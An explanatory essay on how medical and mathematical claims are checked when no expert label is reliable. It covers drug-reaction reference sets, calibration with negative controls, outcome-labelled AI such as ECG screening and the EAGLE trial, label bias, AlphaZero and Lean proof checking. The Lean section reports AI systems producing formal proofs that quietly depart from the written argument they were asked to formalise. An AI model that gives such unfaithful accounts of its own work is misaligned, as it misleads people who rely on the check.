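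*A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* describes the largest reference set, which covers 1,344 drugs and 4,485 reactions, or about six million drug-reaction pairs. The set classes 141,729 pairs as true and only 2,330 as false. It leaves the rest, nearly 98%, unclassified.

### Scoring a method on what people already know

A reference set can also be too closely related to the data a method searches. The European EU-ADR set, for instance, takes its examples from summaries in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* tests a method that searches MEDLINE, so its developers used OMOP's set, which depends less on MEDLINE.

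Language models make this overlap harder to avoid. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* uses OMOP's 399 pairs to test language models on drug reactions. Such models were probably trained on many of the labels and papers behind OMOP's answers. A high score would then show that a model has learned known reactions, which is useful for looking them up, but would be poor evidence that it can find new ones.

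False pairs can make a test circular too. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* explains that choosing a false pair can involve checking that the drug and the illness do not appear together unusually often in case reports. Disproportionality methods look for pairs that do appear together unusually often, so they would automatically get nearly all of these false pairs right.

One remedy is to use the date a reaction became officially known. *A Time-Indexed Reference Standard of Adverse Drug Reactions* took 62 true drug-reaction pairs from changes the FDA made to drug labels in 2013, such as new warnings. A researcher can give a method only the reports from before a change and see whether it would have flagged the reaction. The paper made its 75 false pairs by shuffling the same drugs and reactions and checking by hand that the labels did not list the new pairs. A method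 therefore cannot score well just by flagging drugs or reactions with many reports.

This test is much fairer, but it may still be partly circular, because the FDA may have changed a label in response to the same reports that the method searches. Every true pair is also a reaction that somebody eventually noticed, so it is still unknown how well a method can find reactions that everyone missed.

### Why most alarms can be false

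Reference sets also contain a far higher share of true pairs than a real search does. In OMOP's set, 41% of the pairs are true. The table compares that set with a hypothetical search of 10,000 pairs, of which 100 (1%) are true. It shows how a method with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would perform on each.

| | Search of 10,000 pairs | OMOP's set |
|---|---|---|
| Real reactions | 100 | 165 |
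| Real reactions flagged | 80 | 132 |
| False pairs flagged | 495 | 12 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are real | 14% | 92% |

In the real search, the method flags 5% of the 9,900 false pairs, or 495, along with 80 real ones. About six in seven of the 575 flagged pairs are therefore false alarms. For half of the flagged pairs to be real, the method's specificity would have to rise to 99.2%.

If researchers run the 575 pairs through a second test with the same accuracy, it should keep 64 of the 80 real reactions and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 72% of the remaining pairs would then be real, but the two tests together would miss 36 of the original 100 reactions, compared with 20 for the first test alone. This calculation holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A newspaper story may lead patients to report a reaction and their doctors to look for it and write it in the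 hospital records, so both sources could be wrong for the same reason.

### Measuring a study's error with harmless pairs

The second test is often a study of health records. Such a study can find a false link if the people who took the drug differ in age or illness from the people they are compared with. Researchers can measure some of this error without knowing whether the drug causes the reaction.

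Researchers check for bias with negative controls, which are drug and illness pairs where they are confident that the drug has no effect. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a network of health data researchers, describes a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that also looked at broken arms, concussion and tonsil removal, which presumably do not cause multiple sclerosis. Two of these three showed a statistically significant link to it. If the study had no bias and the three results were independent, the chance of two or more significant links at the usual 5% level would be about 0.7%. The study's other links are therefore suspect as well.

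Schuemie and colleagues apply the idea on a larger scale in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*. One of their controls for studies of depression treatments is an ingrown nail, which they believe no antidepressant causes. But older people get more ingrown nails, and doctors may prescribe some antidepressants mainly to older people. If so, a study that doesn't adjust properly for age will show a link between those drugs and ingrown nails.

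A program first searches published papers, case reports and product labels for candidate controls, which are illnesses with no sign of a link to the drugs in question. The researchers then run the same study on every control, with the same data and the same adjustments for age and illness. Each control should give a risk ratio of 1, apart from random error, but in practice the ratios may cluster around another number and vary more than chance would explain.

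The next step, calibration, uses those results to judge the ratio of real interest. An ordinary significance test divides the logarithm of the ratio by its standard error, s. The calibrated version is

z = (log ratio − μ) / √(s² + τ²)

where μ is the average bias among the controls, on the same logarithmic scale, and τ measures how much the bias varies from one control to another. Suppose a study finds that a drug raises the risk of an illness by half, a ratio of 1.5, with s = 0.1. The ordinary z is 0.405/0.1, or about 4, and chance would produce a result that extreme only about once in 20,000 studies. But suppose the harmless controls have ratios of about 1.22 on average, so μ is 0.2, and τ is 0.15. Then

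z = (0.405 − 0.2) / √(0.01 + 0.0225) ≈ 1.14

which would happen about one time in four. The study could easily produce a ratio of 1.5 for a harmless drug.

*Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* calibrated its results in this way when it examined whether a group of antibiotics makes the body's main artery bulge or tear. Its controls were 38 other drugs, including vitamin C and the hay fever drug cetirizine. Calibration barely changed the results of *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*. Before calibration, between 91% and 96% of the controls' 95% confidence intervals included 1, depending on the data source, which is close to the 95% expected from an unbiased study.

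The bias may differ when a drug does have an effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that correcting a confidence interval therefore requires positive controls, whose effect is known, as well as negative controls. Real positive controls with an effect of known size are rare, so researchers can make artificial ones by adding extra cases of illness to the data for a negative control.

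One group of critics found that calibration often reduced false alarms but greatly increased the number of real effects that studies missed. In the example above, the drug might really raise the risk by half, and researchers using the calibrated test would still dismiss the effect. The controls also have to suffer from the same biases as the question of interest. If doctors avoid giving a drug to people with weak hearts, for example, studying ingrown nails won't reveal that bias. Someone who knows the medicine has to think of such problems and decide which pairs are harmless.

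### Ceftriaxone, lansoprazole and the heart

One suspected interaction has been tested in several different ways. Lorberbaum, Sampson and colleagues (2016), in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions*, searched 1.8 million case reports for pairs of drugs that together lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically. If this interval gets too long, a dangerous heart rhythm can follow. Their top candidate was the common antibiotic ceftriaxone taken with lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid.

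They next analyzed 1.6 million electrocardiograms from 380,000 patients at their own hospital, which gave them a measured label that did not depend on anyone suspecting the drugs. Patients on both drugs had longer QT intervals after correction for heart rate, by up to 12 milliseconds in white men. They were also 1.4 times as likely to have an interval above 500 milliseconds, a level that doctors take seriously.

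The third test was in the laboratory. Heart cells recover after each beat by letting potassium out, partly through a channel called hERG. The two drugs together blocked this channel at concentrations that patients reach. As a negative control, the researchers also paired lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic that had shown no sign of an interaction in the reports. They found no significant effect from this pair in either the electrocardiograms or the laboratory.

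The three tests have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Publicity can produce case reports, for example, but it can't affect whether the drugs block a potassium channel. However, none of the tests showed that patients came to harm, since a longer QT interval is only a proxy for a dangerous heart rhythm. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science* reports that Dan Roden of Vanderbilt University, in an accompanying editorial, thought the findings were not yet conclusive enough to tell patients to avoid the pair. He recommended a small clinical trial.

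Seven years later, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, looked for actual harm among 31,152 patients in 13 Ontario hospitals. All of them took ceftriaxone with either lansoprazole or another drug of the same type. A dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest occurred in 3.4% of the lansoprazole group and 1.2% of the others. The lansoprazole patients were sicker to begin with. For example, 9.3% had been in intensive care before treatment, compared with 1.9% of the others. After adjustment for this and many other differences, the gap was 1.7 percentage points and the risk ratio was 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.7).

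The death rates are a reason to be cautious about the heart result. After the same adjustment, the lansoprazole group's death rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. Even if every extra patient with a cardiac arrest or dangerous rhythm had died, this would explain less than a quarter of the gap. Bai and colleagues suspect that part of it comes from unmeasured differences between the groups, which could also have inflated the heart result. The lansoprazole patients were four times as likely to be in hospital because they had inhaled food or fluid, so perhaps doctors chose the drug for people who had trouble swallowing.

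The outcome was also less specific than the theory, because only 33 of the 445 patients who had one of the heart events had a recorded dangerous rhythm. The others had cardiac arrests, which have many causes. The database held no electrocardiograms or exact dates for these events. Bai and colleagues still think hidden differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they ask others to repeat the study.

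Mitsuboshi and colleagues ran a similar analysis in 2024 with a large Japanese hospital database and also found a higher risk. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *研究報告の報告状況* (2025) lists their paper among the research reports on drug safety from late 2024. The agreement between two countries makes chance an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against bias, because the Japanese study lacked some of the same data, including electrocardiograms and dates. *Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found similar rates of serious events with ceftriaxone and other antibiotics of its type, but its patients took pantoprazole, so it did not test the interaction with lansoprazole.

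In *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole*, Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 146 sudden deaths at a Tokyo hospital over ten years and found three patients who had taken both drugs in the previous 24 hours. All three were on dialysis. One already had a long QT interval and was taking another drug that lengthens it, and one had low potassium. The first heart trace after each collapse did not show the rhythm expected if the interaction were the cause, but it may have been recorded too late to catch it. Even with ten years of research on this interaction, a reviewer could not say with any confidence what killed these three patients.

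The evidence that the combination affects the QT interval is fairly strong, and the evidence that it causes cardiac arrests is suggestive. None of the later studies was the trial Roden recommended.

### Paroxetine, pravastatin and blood sugar

Nicholas Tatonetti, one of Lorberbaum's co-authors, had earlier led a similar search. In 2011 he and his colleagues reported that paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol, raise blood sugar when people take them together.

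Later evidence on this pair seems much thinner. *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022), a review for doctors, repeats that the combination may raise average blood sugar, without testing this. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* examined FDA reports from 2004 to 2024 and found no signal for high blood sugar with pravastatin. Pravastatin's reporting odds ratio was 0.75, compared with 6.11 for atorvastatin, another statin. This suggests that pravastatin alone is an unlikely cause, but it does not refute an interaction, because the analysis covered pravastatin in general and not the patients who also took paroxetine. Confirming or refuting the 2011 claim would take blood sugar measurements from new patients who take both drugs.

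### What is left for expert review

Experts are a poor source of labels for single cases, especially unclear ones. Discussion makes their judgements more consistent but does not show that they are correct. Their knowledge has been more useful for designing and criticising the tests. Bai and colleagues chose a comparison group that also took acid-reducing drugs, because patients who take none tend to be healthier. They also recognised that the difference in deaths was too large to be explained by the mechanism they were studying, a problem that a program could have failed to detect even after calculating both risk ratios.

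Someone also has to decide what to do before the evidence is complete, and that decision depends on the available alternatives. Bai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their results but suggest that doctors giving ceftriaxone to a patient on lansoprazole check whether the patient needs an acid-reducing drug and, if so, consider a different one. Switching is easy and probably does the patient little harm if the interaction turns out not to exist. For a drug with no good substitute, the same evidence might justify only closer monitoring.

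## Medical predictions trained on a later measurement instead of a doctor's reading

Many medical questions, unlike the cause of a suspected drug reaction, can be answered by a second test or by waiting. An ultrasound scan shows how well a heart pumps, and three years of follow-up show whether a patient develops cancer in that time. Researchers can therefore train a network to use a cheap test, such as a photograph of the eye, to predict a more expensive measurement or a later event recorded for the same patient. In 2020, Schaekermann and Homan forecast that medical datasets would move towards objective outcomes like these.

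A network trained on doctors' readings of a scan learns to repeat those readings, including the mistakes. If the label is a later measurement instead, the network can use any pattern in the scan that correlates with that measurement, even one no doctor has noticed.

Some labels depend on a doctor's reading even when they appear not to. *Weak Supervision for Science and Medicine* (Dunnmon and Ré, 2020) describes a method that takes labels for scans from the reports doctors had already written about them. The method cut the labelling work by 93% on average, but the network still learns to predict what the doctors wrote.

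### Sex and age from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks at Google on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The labels were facts from the patients' records, such as age, sex and blood pressure. The researchers tested the networks on two separate groups, 12,026 British volunteers and 999 patients from a screening service for diabetic eye disease.

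For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in both groups. If one picks a man and a woman at random, the network gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye doctors have no established way to tell a man's retina from a woman's, and Poplin and colleagues list sex among the traits nobody had thought such photographs could reveal. They compared the network with guessing, not with eye doctors. The prediction has no medical use, since a clinic already knows its patients' sex. But the recorded sex is almost always correct, so the score is good evidence that the photographs contain information about sex that people had overlooked.

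The other predictions varied in accuracy. The network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average among the British volunteers, compared with 7.1 years from always guessing the average age. For body mass index, the error was 3.29 points, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average.

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which volunteers would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. But the test included only 150 such events, and age alone and blood pressure alone each reached 0.66. The network can estimate both from the photograph, so it may add little to what a doctor learns from the patient's age and a blood pressure reading. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) lists later studies that predicted smoking and high blood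 pressure from the retina, and one that examined how age and sex influence the other predictions.

### Electrocardiograms labelled by ultrasound

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It does not directly show how much blood the heart pumps. For that, doctors use an ultrasound scan to measure the ejection fraction:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full

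The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 78 after the beat, the ejection fraction is 35%. Doctors can treat a low ejection fraction, but it can go unnoticed for years.

In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia, Kapa and colleagues trained a network on ECGs paired with ultrasound results from 44,959 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The network learned to identify, from the ECG alone, patients with a weak heart, defined as an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On 52,870 other patients, it found 86.3% of those with a weak heart and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy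 and colleagues, 2021), a review by some of the same researchers, describes the patterns such networks detect as "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters".

Some of the network's false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients whose ultrasound showed no weakness, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop it later. The ultrasound may have been accurate that day but missed a disease that was just beginning. Only later records could show this, so the network's measured accuracy depends on when the label is taken.

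### The EAGLE trial

A network can do well on old records and still be useless in a clinic, because doctors may ignore it or may already be finding the patients it flags. The Mayo Clinic tested its ECG algorithm in a randomised trial called EAGLE. The clinic had a stake in the result, since it had developed the algorithm and licensed it to a company (Medical Xpress, 2021).

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the main findings of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, from 45 clinics or hospitals, either to receive the algorithm's results or to carry on as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of ordinary care. The algorithm analysed every ECG, but only the 181 clinicians in the first group, and not the 177 in the other,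 could see the results.

If the result was positive, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, more emails followed if the clinician neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining.

| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
| New diagnoses, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
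| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Had an ultrasound, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Had an ultrasound, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

A new diagnosis meant an ejection fraction of 50% or less, found within 90 days of the ECG. The alerts led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true gain could be very small.

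*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each group, 22% to 23% of flagged patients who had an ultrasound had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The alerts thus found more cases by getting more flagged patients scanned, and each scan was about as likely to find a case as it was without the alerts.

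The trial did not show whether earlier diagnosis helped anyone, so Thao and colleagues simulated the rest of the patients' lives, using results from older treatment trials. They estimated a gain of 0.014 years of healthy life per patient, or about five days, at an extra cost of $386. They assumed that about a third of the flagged patients who never had an ultrasound had a weak heart. This looks high, since ultrasounds found a weak heart in fewer than a quarter of those who had the scan, and it probably makes the alerts look somewhat more valuable than they were.

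### Newer trials and cancers on "normal" scans

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with their own algorithm at a Taiwanese hospital (*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). They randomised 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% in the other group.

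The alerts seem to have worked differently from those in EAGLE. The two groups had ultrasounds equally often, but among flagged patients who had one, the scan found a low ejection fraction in 34% of the alert group and 20% of the control group. Flagged patients in the alert group also saw a cardiologist more often, so specialists may have picked the right patients to scan more often. Tsai and colleagues looked into this only after seeing the data, so the explanation is tentative. About the same share of each group died within 30 days (4.3% and 4.5%).

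Neither trial was designed to show that patients benefit, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. The Mayo Clinic's next trial also measures diagnosis rates, according to the clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*.

Developers have since extended the method to other heart problems. NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group in New York, helped build EchoNext, which learned to detect structural heart disease from 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds. *AI ECG Screening Tools Enter Clinical Trials After Outperforming Doctors*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that EchoNext was right on 77% of 3,200 ECGs, compared with 64% for 13 cardiologists. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the work, told Physics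 World that he had read more than 10,000 ECGs and could not see what the model detects. A trial in eight emergency departments is due to end in 2026. *‘Superhuman’ AI tool could fast-track heart disease diagnosis from a routine ECG* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a tool from Imperial College London, now on trial with NHS patients, learned from 10 million ECGs and their accompanying medical reports.

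A later diagnosis can also serve as the label for an older scan. In 2026 the Mayo Clinic announced results for REDMOD, a model for detecting early pancreatic cancer in abdominal CT scans. Its researchers collected nearly 2,000 scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, including some from patients later diagnosed with the disease. REDMOD flagged 73% of those patients' scans. Particle.news' *Mayo Clinic AI Finds Preclinical Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT* reports a figure of 39% for radiologists and a median lead of 475 days over diagnosis.

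The comparison understates radiologists' performance because it leaves out every cancer they caught the first time. False alarms are a bigger problem for using the model. Particle.news gives its specificity as about 88%. If 10 of every 10,000 people who have a CT scan for some other reason had a hidden pancreatic cancer, the model would flag about seven of those 10, along with roughly 1,200 people without it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* notes that the findings still need testing on new patients as they come in, and the researchers plan a trial.

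### Patients' pain as the label

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study a 2021 experiment designed to separate these explanations. The researchers trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, then tested it on 1,295 patients it had not trained on. Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients whose X-rays received the same grade from radiologists, but it fell to 6.1 among patients with the same predicted score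 from the network. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%.

The network did more than work out patients' race from the X-rays and predict more pain for Black patients, which was a reasonable worry after the retinal results. Its scores also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which a network that had only learned to recognise race could not do. The mix of patients used for training also affected how much of the gap the network explained. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, it explained 2.3 times as much as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large mixed groups.

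This is strong evidence that expert labels can limit a model. A network trained only on the grades would have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* explains that the experts' work still helped, because the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had marked on the X-rays. The researchers could not say what the network had found in the knees. Its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades.

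### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. One widely used algorithm ranked patients by their predicted health costs. Cost is a convenient label because it is already in the billing records and sicker people usually cost more.

Cost also depends on how much care people get. Suppose one patient has an illness score of 10 but gets only 60% of the care she needs, while another has a score of 7 and gets all of it. If cost is proportional to illness score times the share of needed care received, their costs are in the ratio 6 to 7, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will rank the healthier patient above the sicker one.

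Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in 2019. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, largely because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the problem would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

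The recorded costs were correct, and more data or a better network would only have made the predictions of cost more accurate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines "label bias" as the use of a biased proxy in place of what one wants to predict. Testing the algorithm against later costs could not have revealed this bias. Someone had to suspect that cost was the wrong outcome and compare the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of illness.

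Replacing an expert's opinion with recorded data therefore reduced a racial disparity in the knee study but produced one here. Pain is close to what knee treatment is meant to relieve, whereas cost depends partly on who gets treated.

### A heart-valve model that passed the wrong test

Later outcomes can also be used to check a model that learned from other labels. In *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, Fries, Varma and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find people whose aortic valve has two flaps instead of three. They wrote five rules about the valve's shape and brightness in each image, and used the method behind Snorkel to combine the rules' outputs into labels for 4,239 heart scans. The network trained on these labels did much better than one trained on 106 scans labelled by a cardiologist. But the test set included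 only three patients with the malformation, and agreement among the three cardiologists who labelled it was low (a kappa of 0.35).

Fries and colleagues then ran the network on 9,230 new people and looked at their medical histories. Of the 570 people it flagged, 10.4% had suffered a major cardiac event such as a heart attack, compared with 5.9% of the others, a 1.8-fold difference in risk.

A model can pass a test against real outcomes even when most of its positive answers are wrong. When a cardiologist reviewed 100 of the scans the network had flagged, only 28 showed the malformation. Another 47 showed a different valve problem, and 25 showed only turbulent blood flow or a fault in the image. The network had mostly found people with some kind of valve disease, who would be expected to have more heart trouble anyway. The comparison also did not adjust for age, and it counted events starting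 ten years before people joined the study, so some happened before the scan.

### Choosing the outcome, the patients and the response

Even with an ultrasound measurement, researchers have to choose a cutoff for who counts as ill. The cutoff was an ejection fraction of 35% in Attia and colleagues' study, 50% in EAGLE, and 40% in Thao and colleagues' study. In EAGLE's alert group, 2.1% of patients were newly diagnosed using the 50% cutoff, but only 0.9% would have been using a 40% cutoff.

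The method also restricts training to patients who have both measurements. Doctors normally order a heart ultrasound because they suspect a problem, so the network presumably learned from people sicker than those having a routine ECG. The British volunteers in the retinal study, by contrast, were relatively healthy, which is why it had so few cardiac events to learn from.

Someone must also decide what happens after a positive result. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes how EAGLE's designers worked with several groups of physicians to develop the report for clinicians. The report recommended an ultrasound but left the decision to the clinician. Of the 692 patients flagged in the alert group, 349 never had the ultrasound, so nobody knows how many of them had a weak heart.

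## Automatic checks on answers nobody knows

In games, mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer in seconds, without a patient, an instrument or a long wait.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633. Someone who tries dividing by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5 and so on) will need 24 attempts to find one that divides it exactly. But if a program proposes 89 and 97, a single multiplication shows they are correct, even if nobody knew the answer before.

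A computer can quickly add up the length of a proposed route through 50 cities, but the total doesn't show whether a shorter route exists. An automatic check works only if someone can state what makes an answer right in a form a program can test.

### Games that produce their own labels

The rules of a game are the cleanest example. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. Its network takes in a position and produces two things: v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and a probability p for each legal move. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and this gives an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z. Training then reduces

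error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large.) If the network expected 0.4 in some position and the program went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term pushes the network's first guess about each move towards what the search found.

The result z is always correct for the game played, but it can mislabel the position. Early in training both sides play almost at random, so the program often loses from a winning position, and that position gets the label −1. As the program gets better, fewer positions are mislabelled, and the more accurate labels improve the network further. After about 44 million practice games of chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing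 6.

The method needs complete rules that a computer can apply with little computation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and cover everything that can happen on the board. Nobody has such rules for what a drug does in a human body, so a program can't discover side effects by practising on simulated patients.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Users can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved, so readers check that none remain. Quartz reported that the AI-generated solutions to ten old problems that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry".

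If Lean's kernel accepts a proof with no gaps and no added axioms, the formal statement is a theorem, barring a bug in the kernel. This holds whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, and however many earlier attempts failed. Lean is useful for training as well as for checking finished work, because wrong attempts do little harm if the kernel rejects them.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose someone wants a proof of the well-known theorem that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube. If they forget to write "positive" in the Lean version, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A program could then "disprove" the theorem in one line, and Lean would accept this. A person has to check that the formal statement, and the definitions it relies on, match what they meant, because the kernel can't. This is usually far less work than reading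 the whole proof.

A second gap can exist between a Lean proof and its counterpart in ordinary mathematical prose, because the Lean proof can be valid even when the prose proof is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. A user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

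Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI system translating proofs into Lean keeps revising its version until the kernel accepts it. No step checks whether the Lean proof follows the original reasoning, so the system can succeed by repairing a mistake in the original or switching to a different argument.

The main case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can break down within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had constructed such a breakdown. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

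The written proof and the Lean version do not match. In one lemma, the written proof bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean result needs m + 5. The Lean result is therefore weaker and does not establish the lemma as written. Elsewhere, the Lean version replaces a bound with a different one and proves it by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean version does not verify it. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

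This is probably not a serious problem for the theorem itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians read proofs for methods they can use elsewhere, and anyone who uses the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a statement the computer never checked.

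Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they describe as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This result concerns the hardest possible texts, so it does not rule out a careful translation of an ordinary paper. In their study, ChatGPT found the discrepancy in the lemma in under four minutes when they asked it to look.

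### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

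Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. A proof checker catches this kind of error if it receives the step in the form the author wrote.

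About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed. Without them, outsiders have only the model's best results and little idea how often it produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

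Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Other readers struggled with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. By late November 2026, mathematicians had found errors that invalidated the conclusions of several more manuscripts, and OpenAI had corrected those manuscripts. There seems to be no independent count of how many of the 722 are right.

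For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, checking is now the slow part. The model produces a result in a few hours, but a specialist may need weeks to be sure it is correct. OpenAI had already met this problem in February 2026, when it attempted ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its report on those attempts, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt warns that his profession isn't adapting to what is coming. According to the article, there may soon be more subtly wrong proofs than people can review.

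On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Until they are convinced, or a proof checker accepts a formal version, outsiders have no way to judge the claim.

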